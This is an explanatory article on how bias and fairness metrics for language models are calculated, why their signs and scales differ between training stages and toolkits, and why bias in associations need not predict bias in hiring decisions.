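# Why Fairness Metrics Disagree Across the Stages of a Language-Model Pipeline

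## The stages of the pipeline and what can disagree between them

A language model estimates which words are likely to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. Chatbots, résumé screeners and many other systems use these models. A fairness metric, or bias metric, is a number that compares how a model handles different social groups, such as women and men. Researchers compute these metrics at several points between a model's first training and its use in a real decision, and the results often conflict. In word tests, language models tend to link men with careers and women with family. They also write stories in which most lawyers are women, and they shortlist women for jobs slightly more often than equally qualified men. Whether these results contradict each other depends on what each metric measures and on which version of which model researchers tested.

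### From raw text to a decision

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run a large body of text through the model and adjust its weights (the numbers inside it) until it predicts missing or upcoming words well. The model learns from which words occur together, so it picks up stereotypes along with grammar, as Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

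Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on sample requests paired with good answers. In preference optimization, they raise the model's probability of giving the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for answers that score well, for instance on problems whose solutions a program can check. Many developers now add a mid-training stage before post-training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text.

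In an older approach, developers do not build an assistant but attach a classifier to a pretrained model and fine-tune both on labelled examples of a single task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, did this with RoBERTa, a model from 2019, and more than 400,000 online biographies, to predict a person's occupation from their biography. Much of the research on how bias passes from one stage to another comes from this setting. Researchers still use its vocabulary, in which upstream means the pretrained model before anyone adapts it to a task, and downstream means the adapted system and the decisions people make with it. Steed and colleagues gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the claim that biases learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour in downstream tasks.

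What researchers can measure depends on the stage. A base model has word probabilities and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words or sentences. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability of a sentence about Italy being full of lazy people with that of the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". This comparison was possible at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training. Before mid-training, however, the checkpoints often failed to give valid answers to test questions, even with five worked examples in the prompt. A researcher who wants one measure for the whole pipeline is therefore largely limited to probabilities, while the people who use the finished model see only its text and its choices.

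After post-training, evaluators can examine the text a model writes, such as answers, stories and letters of recommendation. Once the model has a task, they can measure error rates and selection rates. For example, Steed and colleagues measured how often their classifier recognised a surgeon's biography when it used "she" and when it used "he", and an auditor of a hiring system can count callbacks.

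### Representational and allocational harm

These measurements concern different kinds of harm. A representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group, for example by stereotyping it or leaving it out. An allocational harm occurs when a group unfairly receives fewer resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) credit the distinction to two 2017 works, one by Barocas and others and one by Crawford.

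Research on bias often treats a stereotyped portrayal as an early warning of a lost job. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many measured stereotypes but justified the work by imagined effects on résumé filtering, which they did not measure. Thirty of the papers named allocational harms as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Hiring audits have since become common, so the count is out of date, but researchers still infer allocational harms from stereotypes. The link is plausible in places. Steed and colleagues point out that female surgeons could get fewer callbacks if an employer used a classifier that misses them. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) likewise says that representational harms are often upstream of allocational ones, but that they also do damage in their own right. Stereotyped stories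 and lost jobs are each harmful even when the other is absent.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic metrics

Fairness metrics are also classified as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic metric is calculated from the model's embeddings or word probabilities, without a task. An extrinsic metric measures how a system performs or decides in a particular task. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) traces these terms to a 2020 paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others on static word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The two kinds of metric were easy to distinguish then because an embedding doesn't perform a task by itself. Researchers used distances between words as intrinsic metrics, and the errors of a finished system built on those embeddings, such as a hate-speech detector, as extrinsic metrics.

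Prompting has blurred the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic tests. People now use a model by typing instructions, often with no further training, so the model being tested is the same as the model in use. In an example from Lum and colleagues, one test feeds the model the words "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities of male and of female words coming next, which looks intrinsic. But a researcher could instead let the model complete the sentence thousands of times and count the male and female words, which looks like an extrinsic test of text generation. With enough completions, both procedures give the same number.

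Researchers have also come to use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in different ways. Some call any test intrinsic if they run it before fine-tuning, even a question-answering test. Delobelle and colleagues use "extrinsic bias" for bias that enters with the fine-tuning data, which describes where the bias came from rather than how it was measured. Two papers can therefore agree on every number and still classify the same test differently. The terms are still useful as a rough guide if a study also names the model version, the prompt and the quantity it counted.

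### One applicant screener, measured three ways

Suppose an employer uses an assistant model to screen job applicants and wants to know how it handles gender.

One option is to test the model's associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, prompt a model with a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and ask it to write a man's or a woman's name, such as Ben or Julia, after each. The score runs from -1 to 1, with positive values for stereotyped pairings. The test looks extrinsic because it scores written output, but people don't normally use models for this task. All eight post-trained models in the study linked science with boys, and the models tended to pair women with home and the humanities. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias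 in Large Language Models*, found similar behaviour in later models, with a mean score of 0.49 across fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The mean fell to 0.30 when the models reasoned through intermediate steps before answering, so a single model's score can depend on whether reasoning is switched on. Nearly all of the drop came from the GPT and Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while Llama 3.3's did not change.

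Another option is to ask models for stories. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write story openings about workers in 106 occupations, with 75 from each model for each occupation, and inferred each main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5. Depending on the model, the average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share in the US labour force. But when the researchers ranked the occupations from most male to most female, the order for all ten models was closer to people's stereotypes of the jobs than to real employment figures. The same stories therefore overrepresent women and still follow stereotypes about which jobs are *more* female than others.

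Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-2 XL, which predates intensive post-training, and 82% of its stories had male protagonists. They suspect that post-training produced the surplus of female protagonists in later models. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence about the cause because GPT-2 XL also differs from its successors in size, age and training data.

Finally, the employer can look at whom the model shortlists. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a significant advantage for women in ten of thirteen models, no significant advantage in two, and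 an advantage for men in one older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed, and cites work in which ChatGPT's screening reproduced the gendered wording of job advertisements.

The association tests showed stereotypes against women while the shortlisting tests favoured them, but this may not be a true reversal because the studies mostly tested different models. The contrast is weaker in the models that were tested both ways. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the science stereotype and also favoured male candidates, so its measurements agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.52 on the association test across all fifteen stereotypes and showed essentially no gender gap in hiring.

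The association test and the shortlist also measure different things. The first measures which gender the model links with which kind of work, and the second measures which candidate it picks when two people want the same job. A model can steer women towards some occupations and still pick the woman slightly more often within each of them. When Bai and colleagues wrote decision tasks closer to their association test, such as assigning Ben and Julia to lead workshops, one on management and one on weddings, the decisions followed the stereotype.

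### Four meanings of "opposite directions"

Metrics sometimes give the same preference opposite signs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* subtracts the rate of yes answers for women from the rate for men, so Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women appears as -5.80 percentage points. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of women's selection rate divided by men's, so a preference for women appears as +0.119. A reader who compares only the signs will think these findings conflict, although both show a preference for women. Readers can avoid this mistake by stating which group each result favors before comparing them.

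In a real reversal, different groups are at a disadvantage at different stages. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared callback decisions by ten models before and after post-training. The base version of IBM's Granite 4 had a gap of 6.5% against Black applicants, and the post-trained version had a gap of 1.0% in their favour. Even here, most of the change was the original gap closing. Large shifts can also happen without a reversal. In ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, but the base models already favoured them.

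A trade-off occurs when a change to the model improves one metric and worsens another, so detecting it requires measurements before and after the change. In Bone and colleagues' study, post-training made the models more responsive to qualifications, which accounted for 16.5% of the variation in callbacks, up from 9.3%, but it also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. Two metrics for the same bias can also move in opposite directions. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from Reddit. Leaving it out brought gender scores closer to neutral on two stereotype benchmarks, but raised race scores on one and lowered them on the other.

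The last possibility is that two metrics rank models differently. Lum and colleagues scored seven models on three artificial bias tests and on three realistic writing tasks, among them bedtime stories and language exercises. Choosing the least biased model by the artificial tests picked out the best model on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would. Studies of this kind usually report a correlation across models, and a low correlation shows a disagreement about ranking and nothing else. It cannot show which group any model disfavours. Three imaginary models make the point:

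| Model | Association score (above 0 = stereotyped) | Shortlisting gap, men minus women: case 1 | Shortlisting gap, men minus women: case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +2 points | -6 points |
| B | 0.5 | +4 points | -4 points |
| C | 0.7 | +2 points | -2 points |

In case 1, the correlation between association and shortlisting is zero, although every model is stereotyped and favours men in shortlisting. In case 2, the correlation is +1, although every model with a stereotype against women at work favours women in shortlisting. This happens because a correlation compares each model with the average across models, so it does not depend on the neutral value, where a metric shows no difference between men and women.

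When the correlation between association scores and shortlisting gaps is near zero, the association test doesn't help an employer choose a model. A strongly negative correlation would help, because models with higher association scores would reliably have smaller gaps, and the employer could buy the model with the highest score.

Within a single model, a bias can also appear at one point and not at another without changing direction. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a pattern of internal activity that tracks a model's estimate of the user's expertise. Changing only the user's stated race or gender shifted this pattern but hardly changed the reading level of the model's answers, which was the paper's measure of outward behaviour. The internal difference may still affect behaviour. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern in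 a hiring task, the smallest of their three models went from recommending 49.6% of candidates to 74.6%.

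## How the metrics are calculated and what their signs mean

To compare two groups, researchers usually subtract one group's number from the other's, divide one by the other, or count how often one is larger. Somebody has to decide which group goes first. The choice changes nothing about the model, but it determines whether the result is positive or negative, or above or below 1. Seven common metrics, with women and men as the example groups, work as follows:

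| Metric | Calculation | Range | Neutral value | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT effect size | (mean association of set X − mean association of set Y) ÷ standard deviation over both sets | −2 to 2 | 0 | X leans towards attribute A, rather than B, more than Y does |
| StereoSet stereotype score | Share of items on which the stereotyped option is more probable than the anti-stereotyped one | 0% to 100% | 50% | More stereotyped choices |
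| CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | Share of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence has the higher score | 0% to 100% | 50% | More stereotyped choices |
| Pronoun log-probability score | log(probability of "he" with the job visible ÷ probability of "he" with the job hidden) − the same for "she" | No limits | 0 | A stronger link between the job and "he" |
| True positive rate ratio | Women's true positive rate ÷ men's | 0 upwards | 1 | Better recognition of women relative to men |
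| Demographic parity difference | Women's selection rate − men's | −1 to 1 | 0 | More selections of women relative to men |
| Disparate impact ratio | Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0 upwards | 1 | More selections of women relative to men |

The first four metrics are intrinsic. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) divides intrinsic metrics into those that use similarities between embeddings, like SEAT, and those that use word probabilities, like the next three. The last three metrics are extrinsic and need only a list of decisions and each person's group, except that the true positive rate also requires the correct decisions.

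### SEAT

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT extends the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) from words to sentences (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017, introduced WEAT). May and colleagues put each word into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and computed an embedding for each sentence.

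The calculation starts from cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two embeddings point in the same direction. Each target sentence w gets an association with attribute set A over attribute set B:

s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w with A − mean cosine similarity of w with B

The effect size d then compares two sets of targets, X and Y:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

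Suppose that A contains male terms and B female terms, while X contains two career words and Y two family words. The career words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the family words −0.04 and −0.08. The means, 0.08 and −0.06, differ by 0.14. The population formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four, gives a standard deviation of 0.073 and an effect size of 1.92. The sample formula, which divides by three, gives 0.084 and 1.67. May and colleagues say in their supplementary materials that they use the sample formula, as Caliskan and colleagues did. The two formulas give similar results when the word lists are long.

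Suppose the researcher lists the family words first. The numerator becomes −0.14 and the effect size −1.92. Listing the female terms before the male ones instead gives the same result, because every association changes sign. Making both swaps returns the effect size to +1.92. The embeddings are identical in all four cases, so a reader needs to know the order of all four sets to interpret a SEAT score.

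Published formulas also differ in their denominators. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) takes the mean associations over career and family words but divides by the standard deviation across the gendered words. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) gives the same formula. Because a standard deviation is never negative, the choice of denominator can change the size of the result but not its sign.

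Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how strong the associations are. If all four in the example were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.92. A high score means the two sets of words separate cleanly, which can happen even when the associations are weak. *The SAME score* (2022) proves that the effect size reaches its extremes only when every word in X has the same association and every word in Y has exactly the opposite one. Those extremes are −2 and 2 with the population formula, and about −1.73 and 1.73 with the sample formula and four words.

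An effect size of 0 doesn't prove that embeddings are neutral. If the two career words had associations of 0.10 and 0.06 and the two family words had the same values, all four would lean male, but the effect size would be 0. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the effect size can be 0 for biased embeddings. The association of a single word, s, doesn't have this problem, but its largest possible value depends on the attribute words, so researchers who use different attribute words can't compare its size.

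SEAT's significance test is also directional, because the p-value is the share of random regroupings of X and Y that score at least as high as the real grouping. May and colleagues tested whether ELMo, a 2018 model, linked European American names with pleasant words more than African American names. The effect size was −0.38 and the p-value was 1. Practically every random regrouping scored higher, so the association ran strongly the other way, but a one-sided test counts this as no significant effect. (A related test of the same stereotype gave ELMo a p-value of 0.0001, which was one reason May and colleagues doubted SEAT's reliability on this model.) *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) summarises each model by its proportion of significant *positive* effects, which does not distinguish a model with strong reverse associations from a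 model with none.

### Stereotype scores

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had crowdworkers write 16,995 test items, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (stereotyped), "determined" (anti-stereotyped) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. Nadeem and colleagues calculate it for each target term, such as "girl", and then average over the terms. A separate language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the unrelated one.

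Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, used 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics, and in the other sentence it is people who live in mansions. To score a sentence, they hide each of the shared words in turn and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives them:

score = sum of log P(shared word, given all the other words in the sentence)

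The original CrowS-Pairs score estimates how probable "are alcoholics" is, given "trailer parks". StereoSet instead compares the probabilities of the words that differ. Nangia and colleagues avoided this method because a model may give "John" a higher probability than "Shaniqua" merely because "John" is more common in its training text. But Meade and colleagues scored CrowS-Pairs in roughly StereoSet's way, citing doubts about whether the original scores are well calibrated. Two papers can therefore report a "CrowS-Pairs score" for the same model but calculate it differently.

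Both benchmarks count preferences without measuring their strength. A model that barely prefers the stereotype on 60% of items gets the same score as one that strongly prefers it on 60%. Nangia and colleagues note that an unbiased model would score 50% and also have differences close to zero within pairs. Scores for small categories are noisier. CrowS-Pairs has only 60 pairs about disability, and BERT, an early language model, preferred the stereotype in 37 of them, or 61.7%. Sixty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

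The neutral value of 50% is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that lower bias scores are better. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this is not always true of the stereotype score. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, marks the score with a downward arrow, although its text gives 50 as the ideal. Lower scores were better for gender and professions, where all the models compared scored above 50. But anyone who followed the arrow to choose between scores of 45 and 30 would pick the more biased model.

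StereoSet also has a combined score, icat, which discards the direction altogether:

icat = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

A model with a language modelling score of 90 has an icat of 72 whether its stereotype score is 60, which means it leans towards stereotypes, or 40, which means it leans against them.

A preference for stereotypes isn't necessarily a preference against a group. When Nadeem and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on their stereotypes, it classified 59% of them as positive or neutral. The stereotype "Asians are good at math", for example, counts towards the score. So you can't tell from a gender stereotype score of 60% whether women or men are portrayed less favourably.

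### Pronoun probabilities

In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) give BERT a sentence such as "___ is a programmer" and record the probabilities of "he" and "she" for the blank. They then hide the job as well and record the probabilities again, to measure how much the model favours each pronoun without the job. A pronoun's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and the bias score is the score for "he" minus the score for "she".

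In an invented example, a model gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.20 when the job is hidden. When "programmer" is visible, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10. The probability of "he" has grown by a factor of 1.5 and that of "she" has halved, so the bias score is log(1.5) − log(0.5) = 1.10, using natural logarithms. If the job is "nurse" instead, and "he" has 0.30 and "she" 0.25, the bias score is log(0.75) − log(1.25) = −0.51. This links nursing with women, although "he" is still the likelier word. A researcher who didn't correct for the hidden-job probabilities would report the opposite sign. Both results are valid, because the corrected score measures how much naming the job shifts the model toward either pronoun, while the raw comparison measures which pronoun the model is more likely to write.

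This score measures association, and an association with men can be flattering or unflattering. Kurita and colleagues found that BERT associated "he" more strongly than "she" with 80.0% of a list of positive traits and 78.9% of a list of negative traits. Whether a positive score favors men therefore depends on the words being scored.

### Error rates and selection rates

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the collection of online biographies that Steed and colleagues later used, which covers 28 occupations. For each occupation, the paper computes a true positive rate for each gender. The rate for female surgeons, for example, is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. A gender's gap is its rate minus the other gender's rate. If the classifier recognises 60% of female surgeons and 80% of male ones, the gap for women is −20 percentage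 points.

Other researchers divide instead, which gives a ratio of 0.75. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) says that it measures a gap but then describes a low ratio for surgeons. The distinction matters because a gap of 0 means equality, while a ratio of 0 means that the classifier recognises no women.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also prove that a lower rate for an underrepresented gender makes its underrepresentation worse. Suppose women are 20% of surgeons and a recruiter sees only the surgeons the classifier recognised. At the rates above, women make up 15.8% of those the recruiter sees.

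*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) defines demographic parity as requiring a system to make positive decisions at the same rate in every group. This requirement applies regardless of who is qualified. The demographic parity difference subtracts one group's selection rate from another's, and the disparate impact ratio divides one rate by the other.

If an employer selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the disparate impact ratio is 0.60 with men as the reference group and 1.67 with women as the reference group. Both ratios describe the same decisions, but 1.67 looks further from 1. This asymmetry also distorts averages. If two employers have equal and opposite biases, with ratios of 0.60 and 1.67 when men are the reference group, their average ratio is 1.13, which wrongly suggests an overall advantage for women.

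The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Suppose an employer selects 90% of women and 95% of men. The ratio of selection rates is 0.95, which looks close to equal, but the ratio of rejection rates (10% to 5%) is 2.0, so women are twice as likely to be rejected. The difference avoids this problem because only its sign changes, from −5 points for selections to +5 points for rejections. The odds ratio divides women's odds of selection (9 to 1) by men's (19 to 1), and its logarithm also changes only in sign, from −0.75 for selections to +0.75 for rejections.

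### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the disparate impact ratio is four-fifths, or 80%. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under section 4D, enforcement agencies compare each race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If a group's rate is less than 80% of the highest, they generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice screens out that group disproportionately.

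The rule therefore fixes the reference group. If the selection rates are 30% and 50%, the ratio is 0.60 regardless of which group has the lower rate, and the practice fails the test. The ratio can never exceed 1, so readers can tell which group is at a disadvantage only if the report names it.

The rule compares selection rates, so an employer who takes 90% of women and 95% of men passes comfortably, despite rejecting women at twice the rate of men. Under Section 4D, a difference small enough to pass the test can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and one large enough to fail may not count if it is based on a handful of applicants. Failing the test isn't proof of illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job.

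The federal government has since retreated from enforcing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to deprioritise them, and that September the EEOC moved to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. Workers can still sue without the EEOC's support, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal that law. The 80% threshold is less secure than the right to sue because it comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the order did not repeal but which agencies can withdraw.

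Outside federal enforcement, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers must publish the resulting impact ratios. The city's rules also use the most selected group's rate as the denominator, but they set no minimum passing ratio.

### What the toolkits calculate

Most practitioners calculate these metrics with software, and the main packages use different sign conventions. In IBM's AI Fairness 360, the user specifies which group is privileged, and the package subtracts that group's selection rate from the unprivileged group's. A negative difference means the unprivileged group is at a disadvantage. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive difference means a disadvantage for the group the user has marked as disadvantaged. For the ratio, both packages divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's.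 By default, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest and divides the lowest by the highest, regardless of which groups have those rates.

With women as the unprivileged group, the packages give these results:

| Toolkit | Difference if women 30%, men 50% | Difference if women 50%, men 30% | Ratio if women 30%, men 50% | Ratio if women 50%, men 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
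| SageMaker Clarify | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Fairlearn | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If a team switches from AI Fairness 360 to Clarify, the sign of the difference it measures between groups will flip, even if its model hasn't changed. A team that uses Fairlearn's summary figures won't notice if an update turns a disadvantage for women into an equal disadvantage for men. Fairlearn also provides each group's selection rate, and these rates are the safest figures to record.

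### What absolute values and averages hide

Research papers also commonly follow Fairlearn's convention of reporting gaps without a sign. Czarnowska and colleagues fitted 22 published metrics into one framework and found that researchers most often compare two groups' scores by taking the difference, frequently the absolute difference. Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, defines group fairness as an absolute difference below some tolerance. *FairFil* (2021), a paper on debiasing sentence embeddings, reports the absolute SEAT effect size, and Yifei and colleagues likewise treat a smaller absolute effect size as less bias. An absolute value is enough to tell whether a gap is too large, but it doesn't show which group is behind or whether a fix has reversed the gap.

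Meade and colleagues report both signed effect sizes and their average absolute value, so their results show what taking the absolute value removes. They ran six gender tests from SEAT on BERT, before and after applying several debiasing methods. One method, INLP, removes the directions in embedding space from which a simple classifier can predict gender. It cut the average absolute effect size from 0.620 to 0.204. The six effect sizes behind the 0.204 were 0.317, −0.354, −0.258, 0.105, 0.187 and −0.004. Their signed average, −0.001, looks almost perfectly neutral only because the positive and negative values cancel. The absolute average is less misleading, but it hides that half of the remaining associations run against the stereotype.

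Another method, SentenceDebias, lowered the absolute average to 0.434, but that average hides a stronger bias on one test of maths, arts and gender. The effect size on that test went from −0.124 to −0.626, so a slight association against the stereotype became five times as strong in the debiased model.

A fix can also reverse a bias while appearing to shrink it. Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023), in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, tested GPT-2 on sentence pairs such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter". Their score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the male version. As in StereoSet, 50% is neutral, but here a higher score means the model chooses the male version more often, not the stereotyped one. GPT-2 scored 43.7%, then 55.1% after further training on text with the gendered words swapped. The score moved closer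 to neutral, from 6.3 points away to 5.1, but the model now preferred the male version in most pairs instead of the female one.

Averaging over groups and over individual answers loses information in the same way. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 bias datasets. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others, and these shifts offset each other in the totals. The 21% comes from a dataset of free-text conversations in which another model judged whether each answer was harmful, so some of those flips may be errors by the judge. But 13 to 14% of answers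 also changed on two multiple-choice datasets, which needed no judge.

An easy remedy is to report the signed result for each test and each group next to the absolute average.

### Putting the metrics on one scale

Hua and colleagues rescaled all their metrics to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more bias. This makes it easy to see whether a model got better or worse, but it drops the direction. To compare directions across a pipeline, one needs a scale on which zero always means no difference and a positive number always points to the same group. Four steps get most metrics there:

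1. Name the group. Pick one, say women, and rearrange every comparison so that a positive result points towards women.
2. Name the favourable outcome, such as selection rather than rejection, and recalculate from the underlying rates if the source counted the other one.
3. Take the logarithm of any ratio, so that 0.60 and 1.67 become −0.51 and +0.51.
4. Subtract the neutral value. This is 50% for the stereotype scores and 0 for the rest, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.

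Applied to the examples above, with positive numbers favouring women or linking them with the named job, the steps give:

| Result as reported | Result after conversion |
|---|---|
| SEAT effect size of +1.92 for men and careers | −1.92 |
| Pronoun score of +1.10 for "he" and "programmer" | −1.10 |
| Stereotype score of 60% on gender items | +10 points towards stereotypes, with no group |
| True positive rate ratio of 0.75, women over men | −0.29 |
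| Demographic parity difference of +20 points, men minus women | −20 points |
| Disparate impact ratio of 1.67, men over women | −0.51 |
| Rejection ratio of 2.0, women over men | −0.05, from selection rates of 90% and 95% |

The last row can be calculated only because the selection rates are known. A rejection ratio of 2.0 could also come from selection rates of 20% and 60%, which convert to −1.10. This is a good reason to publish the rates as well as the ratio. On the same logarithmic scale, the four-fifths threshold is −0.22 for whichever group has the lower rate.

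The hiring results from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and from Wang and colleagues were published with opposite signs, but both are positive on this scale. Their sizes still can't be compared, because one is in percentage points, the other is a logarithm, and converting between them requires the underlying selection rates.

Stereotype scores are hard to attach to a group. A gender score combines items about women with items about men, and flattering stereotypes with insulting ones. To get a score for one group, a researcher has to sort the items by the group they describe and by whether the description is favourable, then score each set separately. Interpreting the SEAT and pronoun results also takes judgement. Their negative signs mean that the model links women less with careers and programming, but a researcher still has to argue that this is a disadvantage.

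The metrics also remain in different units. An effect size of −1.92 is in standard deviations and a disparate impact of −0.51 is a logarithm, so these values don't show that the model's associations are almost four times as biased as its decisions.

Two metrics can use the same decisions and the same sign convention but still measure different things. In a hypothetical applicant pool, 50% of men and 30% of women are qualified, and a screener accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. The true positive rate ratio is therefore 1, which converts to 0. The screener also selects 40% of all the men and 24% of all the women, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.60, which converts to −0.51. Both results are correct, and no choice of sign will reconcile them, because the true positive rate ratio compares only qualified applicants, while the disparate impact ratio compares everyone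 who applied.

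## Why bias at one stage need not imply bias at the next

Putting metrics on one scale settles disagreements about signs, but a pretrained model can still look biased against a group that the finished system treats well, or the reverse. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) explain how by separating association bias from empirical fairness, which researchers often treat as one idea. Association bias is a systematic difference in how a model represents the words for different groups. Empirical fairness means a system works equally well for different groups of users.

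### Four groups and seven words

Their thought experiment has a population that lives in the north, east, west and south and speaks a language of seven words. A classifier has to tell whether people are expressing positive, negative or neutral sentiment. One word is positive, one is neutral, and five are negative: a general word of complaint and the words "northern", "eastern", "western" and "southern". Nobody uses the word for their own region. Each group complains about one of the others:

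| Writers | "northern" | "eastern" | "western" | "southern" | General complaint | Positive word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Easterners | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Westerners | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Southerners | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A simple classifier trained on this data links all four regional words with negative sentiment, so it would score as biased against every region on an association test. It is still perfectly accurate for everyone, because the regional words are complaints in this population.

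Now suppose a developer corrects the word "northern" by making it equally probable under all three labels, so the word no longer helps the classifier choose one. Northerners don't benefit, because they never write the word. Southerners use it a quarter of the time, so if each message is one word and the classifier picks a label at random when it has no evidence, its accuracy for them falls from 100% to 83%.

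The size of that loss depends on which label the classifier falls back on, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. Half of all the words people write are negative, so a classifier that falls back on the most common label would still call "northern" negative, and nobody's accuracy would change. Northerners don't benefit whichever label it falls back on.

### Do groups write differently about themselves?

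The correction would help northerners if they used "northern" differently from southerners. Suppose northerners are a small minority who use it proudly in a quarter of their messages, while southerners still use it as a complaint. A classifier that learned mostly from other people's messages would be right 75% of the time for northerners and 100% of the time for southerners. After the correction, with random guessing, it would be right 83% of the time for both.

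Cabello and colleagues call the missing premise the In-Group Affinity Assumption: members of a group use words about themselves more often than outsiders do, or in different ways. More frequent use alone isn't enough for the correction to help. If northerners wrote "northern" more often than others did, but with the same negative meaning, the association would make the classifier *more* accurate on their messages, and removing it would reduce accuracy most on those messages.

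Cabello and colleagues argue that the assumption is mostly false, citing studies in which people write a lot about groups other than their own. Li and Dickinson found that the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. Wei and Santos found that "Palestinians" was typical of Israeli users, while phrases about Israeli detention centres were typical of Palestinian ones. Van Duijnhoven found that Democrats on Twitter mentioned the Republican Party more often than Republicans did.

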